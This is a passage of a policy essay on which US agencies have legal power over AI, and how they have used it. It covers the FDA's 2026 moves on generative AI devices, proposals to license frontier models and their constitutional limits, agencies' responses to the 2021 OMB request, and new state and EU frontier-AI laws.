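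Law firms disagreed about how much had changed. Covington (2026) saw no fundamental deregulation, since most of the old policies remained. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) stressed that companies could now sell more products without review. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) called the change a significant shift, and noted that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on clinical evidence for medical software. Covington is probably right that the wording changed little, but even minor changes in wording can exempt many products from review.

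### The August discussion paper

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. It had let some generative products into a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real patients without first getting authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

On 18 August the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), many companies had expected draft guidance, and a formal policy could be years away. The agency says on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper does not change its policy, and it leaves open whether it would need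 new legal powers.

The paper sorts software by how independently it acts and by how much damage a wrong answer could do. Since nobody can test every question a patient might ask, the FDA suggests assessing a product's "competency" somewhat as medical authorities assess doctors, with exams and then supervision. The agency may also accept more uncertainty before sale if the product is monitored more closely afterwards.

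The FDA plans to evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose model inside it. A developer such as OpenAI could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about its model, which device makers could cite. But filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The agency is therefore not proposing to license frontier models, even those used in medical products.

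The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for software outside the statutory definition. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that hospital and doctor groups wanted the agency to hold technology companies responsible for how the products perform.

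### Whether the FDA held back

The FDA could have tried its tobacco argument on general chatbots. In *Brown & Williamson* the Supreme Court did not decide whether a company can "intend" an effect it never advertises. If a developer knows that a large share of its users treat its chatbot as a therapist, officials could argue that the developer intends that use. Some patient advocates want the FDA to oversee companion chatbots regardless of how companies market them. The agency has shown no sign of trying, so this looks like a refusal that counts against Loevinger's law.

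The FDA probably has several reasons for its restraint. Congress narrowed the definition of a device in 2016, and a bold reading would be hard to defend after *Loper Bright*. The White House wants faster adoption of AI, and the FDA's press release for the discussion paper (FDA (2026)) presents the paper as serving that priority, so the White House may have directed some of the restraint. The tool also fits chatbots badly, for much the same reason it fit cigarettes badly. If a popular chatbot were an unapproved device, the FDA would have to order it off the market or openly ignore its own rules. Companies also wanted light regulation, but I know of no step in this history that satisfies Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

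The FDA has even stretched its powers in order to regulate less, which Loevinger's law does not account for. From 2020 it approved plans that let companies make specified updates to AI devices without a new review each time. Covington points out that Congress did not authorise such plans until several years later.

The power affects companies even when the FDA does not use it. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on medical devices, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI companies in health care were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to jobs such as paperwork. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. The result is rather perverse, because cautious companies avoid making medical products while patients take their medical questions to general chatbots that the FDA has never examined. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers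 those chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

### Utah's AI prescriber

A pilot in Utah may force the FDA to decide. In October 2026 the state let an AI system from Nolla Health begin issuing new prescriptions for acne, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, but later checks only a sample.

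States decide who may practise medicine, and the FDA decides which devices companies may sell. Software that prescribes falls under both powers. Utah can change its rules about prescribers, but it cannot exempt a product from a federal statute. The FDA maintained in its January guidance that software making recommendations directly to patients is a device, so its claim over the acne system grows stronger as doctors become less involved. If the FDA does nothing, Utah's decision will in practice settle the matter for its residents.

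Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Testing the software's competency would complicate the legal question, because states have traditionally examined practitioners.

### Proposals to license frontier models

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might require new AI models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). The voluntary process that Trump created on 2 June was much weaker, and his order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*,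 2026), but Trump worried about slowing American companies down, and the final version allows 30.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export order on Anthropic's models ten days later showed developers that the process was not really voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news", and officials gave the company the "green light" for a general release in July. OpenAI had in effect waited for official approval, although no statute set a standard for the decision or gave the company a right of appeal.

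Some members of Congress want to require a licence for advanced AI models. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to put these models through a federal evaluation before selling them, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would do the testing. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 relies mostly on audits and incident reports but includes an emergency power. Another House bill would give the government authority to shut down a rogue model, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The less demanding approach may be more likely to pass, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that resembled companies' existing practices became law.

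### What a licence would test

The FDA asks whether a particular dose of a drug does more good than harm to patients with a particular disease. A frontier model has no dose or target disease on which to base such a test, so a licensing office would have to choose specific dangers, such as the model helping a novice make a pathogen, and decide how much of each to tolerate.

Nuclear regulation is in some ways a better pattern for AI than drug approval. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how a nuclear plant needs one permission for construction and another for operation, and must include features that prevent accidents. An AI developer might need one permission to train a model and another to release it, and have to show that nobody could steal the weights. But nobody can calculate the effects of a failure in a language model the way engineers can calculate how hot a reactor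 core will get if a pump fails.

Suppose the standard is that fewer than one conversation in a million may give serious help with a weapon. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*, so the developer would need three million clean tests to be reasonably confident of meeting the standard. A computer could run that many, whereas a drug trial with 3,000 patients and no bad reactions cannot rule out a reaction that affects one patient in 1,100. But the calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, and attackers search for wording that works instead of choosing questions at random.

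Passing the tests would therefore mean only that the testers had failed to get dangerous help in the time they had. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, wants companies to report harmful incidents after release too, because testing beforehand "is important, but it is not enough", as quoted by Biometric Update. The FDA depends on similar reports to catch rare side effects from drugs.

### Who would gain

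Irreversibility is a strong argument for licensing. The FDA could track down bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide across the country, but nobody can recall model weights once people have copied them. Developers also know far more about their models than officials do and profit from them, so it is reasonable to give them the burden of proof. Mark and Scher add that governments usually act after a catastrophe, which may be too late for an AI system that nobody can control. The thalidomide case shows how much good one stubborn official can do with the power to refuse approval.

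The best argument against licensing also comes from the 1962 law. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers replied that the decline began before the law and also occurred in other countries. But his general point holds that delaying good drugs harms patients. This harm is less visible than the harm from bad drugs, whose victims can be identified and can sue, because people who die waiting for a good drug seldom know it exists. Licensing AI would cause similar harm if criminals broke into a hospital's systems through a flaw that a model still under review could have found. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in about ten months, and a frontier model would be out of date by then.

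Large developers could afford the process more easily than small ones, and the FDA's funding suggests they could have another advantage. Company fees fund 65 per cent of the agency's work, by one 2022 estimate that the AI Now Institute cites, and the companies negotiate the terms every five years. An AI licensing office funded the same way might depend on only a handful of developers.

A size threshold would spare small developers but leave gaps. The AI Now Institute objects that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 order on AI was above every model then in use, and that a model's danger depends heavily on where people use it. Covering everyone who builds AI would be no better, because the office would have to supervise even retailers such as Walmart.

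### Constitutional limits

Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law, and Mark and Scher think a well-designed one could survive a free-speech challenge. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model and what people use a model to write, but probably not the model's weights. Requiring a licence to release a model could therefore be a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

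Courts allow such licences for speech only with safeguards like those the judges found missing in Bernstein's encryption case. The government must also justify any refusal, whereas in drug approval the applicant must show that the drug should be approved.

Mark and Scher hope to avoid the problem by persuading courts that safety tests regulate what a model does, regardless of the ideas it expresses. The safeguards might then be unnecessary, and the government would need to show only that the licence substantially served an important interest. This argument is plausible for a test of whether a model can break into computers, but less so for a test of whether it will write instructions for a biological weapon, because the danger there comes from the words themselves. For the weapons test, the government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. It could rely on *Holder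 v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack on the United States was coming.

The safest design would give officials a fixed time to test a model. The developer could then release it unless the officials persuaded a judge that it was dangerous. This would be closer to the drug law of 1938, under which Kelsey had to keep finding reasons to refuse approval.

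## What agencies did when asked to list their powers over AI

When the White House asked agencies what powers they had over AI, only one department, Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, gave a full answer. Most agencies published nothing. Their silence is useful evidence because the request covered agencies that had never shown interest in AI, while the well-known disputes involve only agencies that acted.

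In February 2019 President Trump ordered agencies with regulatory powers to review which of those powers applied to AI and to write plans. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions in November 2020, about 16 months late. Its *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) told agencies to publish their plans by 17 May 2021. Each agency had to list the statutes that let it regulate AI, the information about AI it collected from companies, the important AI products within its authority, the rules that held AI back, and any new rules it was considering.

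OMB wanted less regulation. It warned agencies against holding AI to "an impossibly high standard" and suggested that they should often choose not to regulate it. An agency hoping to expand its authority could still have used the form to claim more power over AI.

### One full answer

For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for the plans in October and November 2022, about 18 months after the deadline. Of the 41 agencies they thought probably had to reply, five had published a plan. The Energy Department wrote "None" under every heading. The Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the foreign aid agency USAID named no statutes either. Only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, named any.

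The form's wording may explain some of the empty answers. OMB asked for statutes that authorised rules "specifically" on AI, and in 2021 an honest official could easily have concluded there were none.

HHS read the question much more broadly. Its reply, *OMB M-21-06 (Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications)*, lists nine statutes that HHS thought gave it direct authority over AI and two that might do so indirectly. Five of the nine are anti-discrimination laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Another is a 1992 law on mammogram quality, which HHS thought let it regulate software used in breast scans.

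HHS based its boldest claim on a law about standards and voluntary certification for electronic health records. It said it could regulate an AI application if the application was "involved in the exchange or use of health information". Read literally, this would cover a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about a rash, which goes well beyond setting standards for medical records. HHS has not tried to regulate general-purpose chatbots on this basis.

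HHS also admitted that the usual approval routes for medical devices did not suit software that changes quickly, and said that parts of the FDA's proposed alternative "require new statutory authorities". When an agency asks the legislature for a better power, that counts against Loevinger's law, so the reply contains evidence for both sides.

Two advocacy groups, Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress, later tried to fill the gap that the other agencies had left. Their 2024 report, *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, says in one place that only HHS replied in detail and in another that only HHS complied. Lawrence and colleagues found five plans, which is consistent with the first statement but not the second. The groups reviewed the statutes of the labour, education, housing and financial regulators, among others, and made more than 80 recommendations for using existing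 powers on AI. They wanted agencies to act and did not assess how each proposal would fare in court, so they probably read the statutes generously. Still, their work suggests that many agencies could at least have argued that they had powers over AI, but did not.

### What the silence shows

On a strong reading of Loevinger's law, nearly every agency with an arguable power over AI would claim it. The president had invited agencies to do so, and they only had to fill in a form. Of the 41 agencies, one department made a substantial claim. Some of the 41, such as the Postal Regulatory Commission, are unlikely regulators of AI, but even if half had no plausible power, only about one in twenty of the rest made a substantial claim. The strong reading is therefore very hard to defend.

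Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of staff and leadership, so the other agencies weren't necessarily showing restraint. They cite an estimate that in 2020, 60 per cent of new machine learning PhDs went into industry and less than 2 per cent into government. The instructions were also vague. Nobody published a list of the agencies that had to reply, and when the researchers asked a member of the committee responsible, they got no answer.

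Agencies' response to a second order supports their explanation. In December 2020 Trump told agencies to publish lists of the AI they used themselves. Researchers already knew that 49 agencies and sub-agencies were using AI, and 23 of these had not published a list by late 2022. An agency claims no power over anyone by publishing such a list, so reluctance to regulate cannot explain why the lists were missing. At least eight agencies published a list or an explanation after the researchers released their findings, which suggests they could have done so earlier but had not thought it urgent.

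The request for plans was easy to ignore. OMB sent it two weeks after Trump lost the 2020 election, and by the deadline President Biden had revoked two of the deregulatory orders that the request cited. Lawrence and colleagues also mention James Q. Wilson's view that officials neglect orders that seem remote from their main work. AI seemed more remote before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a week after the researchers finished checking.

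Some agencies may have published nothing out of caution. An agency that claimed power over AI might have had to explain to Congress why it wasn't using that power, while a denial might later have been quoted against it in court, as happened to the FDA over tobacco. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm without the agencies' internal emails.

The 36 agencies that were silent in 2021 include the FCC, the FTC, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon, all of which later used their powers in disputes over AI. Silence was therefore a poor guide to what an agency would do once AI became important or a president took an interest.

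### The joint statements of 2023 and 2024

On 25 April 2023 the leaders of four agencies wrote that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems". Most agencies had not made this kind of claim when asked, but these four volunteered it in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, said in a press release from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The four agencies were the FTC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the CFPB, which supervises lenders, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against discrimination at work.

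The FTC, the CFPB and the Justice Department had published no plan two years earlier, and the EEOC was not among the 41 agencies in the study. A year later nine agencies signed a longer version, DOJ's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). Four of the five new signatories had also published no plan.

Most of the powers the agencies described were ordinary applications of old laws. A lender has to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down, and the CFPB said that a lender could not escape this duty by using software too complicated to explain. The Justice Department told a court that the ban on housing discrimination covers software that screens tenants. In both cases Congress had already prohibited the harm, and it makes little difference to the applicant whether a person or a program caused it. The law firm WilmerHale's *Four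 Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination* (2023) found nothing new in the 2023 statement and interpreted it as a tacit admission that Congress was unlikely to pass a broad AI law soon.

The CFPB had gone further in August 2022, when it said that companies that use algorithms to choose who sees a lender's advertisements are typically "service providers" to that lender, and so could be liable under consumer finance law. It withdrew this interpretation in May 2025, under new leadership. The EEOC had taken its AI guidance off its website that January. No court had ruled against either agency, so these reversals were mostly due to the change of president, as at the FTC.

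The statements also illustrate Kaplan's point that people tend to describe problems in ways that suit their tools. They present AI mainly as a source of discrimination and fraud, which the signatories' laws prohibit. Neither statement discusses a model that could help someone write malware or make a weapon.

### Looking for rules to remove

Since January 2025 the White House has asked agencies to remove barriers to AI rather than list their powers over it. After revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed one that, in the words of HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), tells agencies to "dismantle barriers to U.S. AI innovation". In September 2025 the White House also asked businesses and the public which federal rules were holding AI back.

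HHS, which had claimed the most power in 2021, had much to reconsider. Under Biden's order it had set up a programme to track harmful incidents involving AI in health care, and had finalised a rule requiring transparency about AI in certain health record software, according to Holland & Knight's *Federal AI Legislation and Regulation*. In December 2025 it proposed removing much of that rule. In service of the same policy, the FDA loosened its guidance in January 2026 and the FTC cancelled the Rytr settlement.

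HHS's 2021 reply casts some doubt on how much this will help. It listed ten barriers to AI in health care, and nine were mainly about getting data. Researchers could wait 12 to 18 months for data from the department's own offices, and hospitals were afraid to share records even when privacy law allowed it. Only the tenth barrier concerned the approval of AI devices. The mix of barriers may have changed since then, but removing safety rules will not shorten the wait for data.

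These retreats fit Loevinger's law poorly, since agencies that cannot resist using their powers should have fought harder to keep them. But the agencies were following a president's orders, so the retreats are not good evidence of self-restraint either.

### Whether relying on old law is a fault

*Law Proofing the Future* defends the habit Loevinger mocked, reaching for the tool one already has, at least for courts. It argues that general rules about injury, contracts and fraud have worked for new inventions since the printing press, and that special laws tend to follow a panic. Legislators have to guess where a technology is going. Agencies find the resulting rules slow and legally risky to update, so they turn to guidance and informal pressure, which are harder for the public to challenge.

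This is an argument for general rules about harm, which judges develop case by case. It supports a negligence suit against a company whose chatbot injures somebody, but offers little support for treating a chatbot's answer as an export. Defenders of "existing law" sometimes confuse general rules, such as a ban on fraud by any method, with powers written for something specific, such as a power over shipping, which was written for things that are transported.

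General law is also weak in that courts usually act after the damage is done. If a model helped somebody start an epidemic, the victims might not be able to trace the epidemic to the developer, and no company could pay for the harm.

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that regulators spent a decade designing audits and impact assessments for predictive AI, which does one job. If a bank trains a program to predict who will repay a loan, an auditor can compare the program's predictions with what borrowers did and check whether it makes more mistakes about one group than another. A generative model has no single job to test. The same model may write a children's story and draft a contract, and a good score on a general test is weak evidence of how well it will do either.

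This explains why the 2023 statement was well founded, since its examples mostly concern decisions about loans, homes and jobs. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating particular uses of generative AI and their effects, rather than covering them all with a single law. They argue that these uses have so little in common that such a law would have to rely on technical features, such as the amount of computation used in training, and would be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Their approach leaves plenty for existing agencies to do, though they expect those agencies to need new methods.

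Their advice works well for contracts and children's stories but less well for the dangers of frontier AI. A criminal who uses a model to hack into a hospital is already breaking the law, and the hospital regulator has no authority over the model's developer. Stolen model weights are dangerous whatever the developer sold the model for. For these dangers, it makes sense to regulate the model itself, even if computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

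Some lawmakers have therefore proposed a dedicated AI agency, which in some versions could license models. A single agency could gather the few technical experts willing to work for the government, instead of leaving dozens of agencies to compete for them. It would also be clear whom to blame. But an agency that handled only AI would have a strong incentive to find that AI needs regulating, and it could not easily say, as the FCC did about computers, that its main job was something else.

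### Powers written for frontier AI

Legislators have begun to create powers for this purpose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for a report, and it sets up an office inside the state's financial regulator. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

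The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026 it has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A power designed for a specific problem can reduce the temptation to stretch an old one. After Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, the agency no longer needed to argue that a cigarette was a medical device. Similarly, officials who receive incident reports under SB 53 can learn about a safety failure without having to describe it as false advertising.

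State laws cannot give federal officials power over AI models. SB 53 had been in force for more than five months when Lutnick sent his export order to Anthropic, but it gave him no power. It also would not have let California withdraw Fable, because it works by disclosure and fines. As long as no federal statute covers an urgent danger from a model, federal officials will still be tempted to use export law.

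New regulators can overreach too. California's privacy agency was only three years old when it drafted rules that critics thought might cover spreadsheets. The frontier laws define more carefully whom they cover. The New York office is also housed in a financial regulator, which may restrain it because the regulator has banks and insurers to oversee. But the regulator may equally come to see AI developers as one more kind of firm to supervise.

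The European law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but a powerful model could do damage while its developer is still testing it. Officials may soon want to extend the law to cover that stage. The Commission would then have to choose, as the FCC did over cable, between interpreting its statute broadly and waiting for the legislature to change it.
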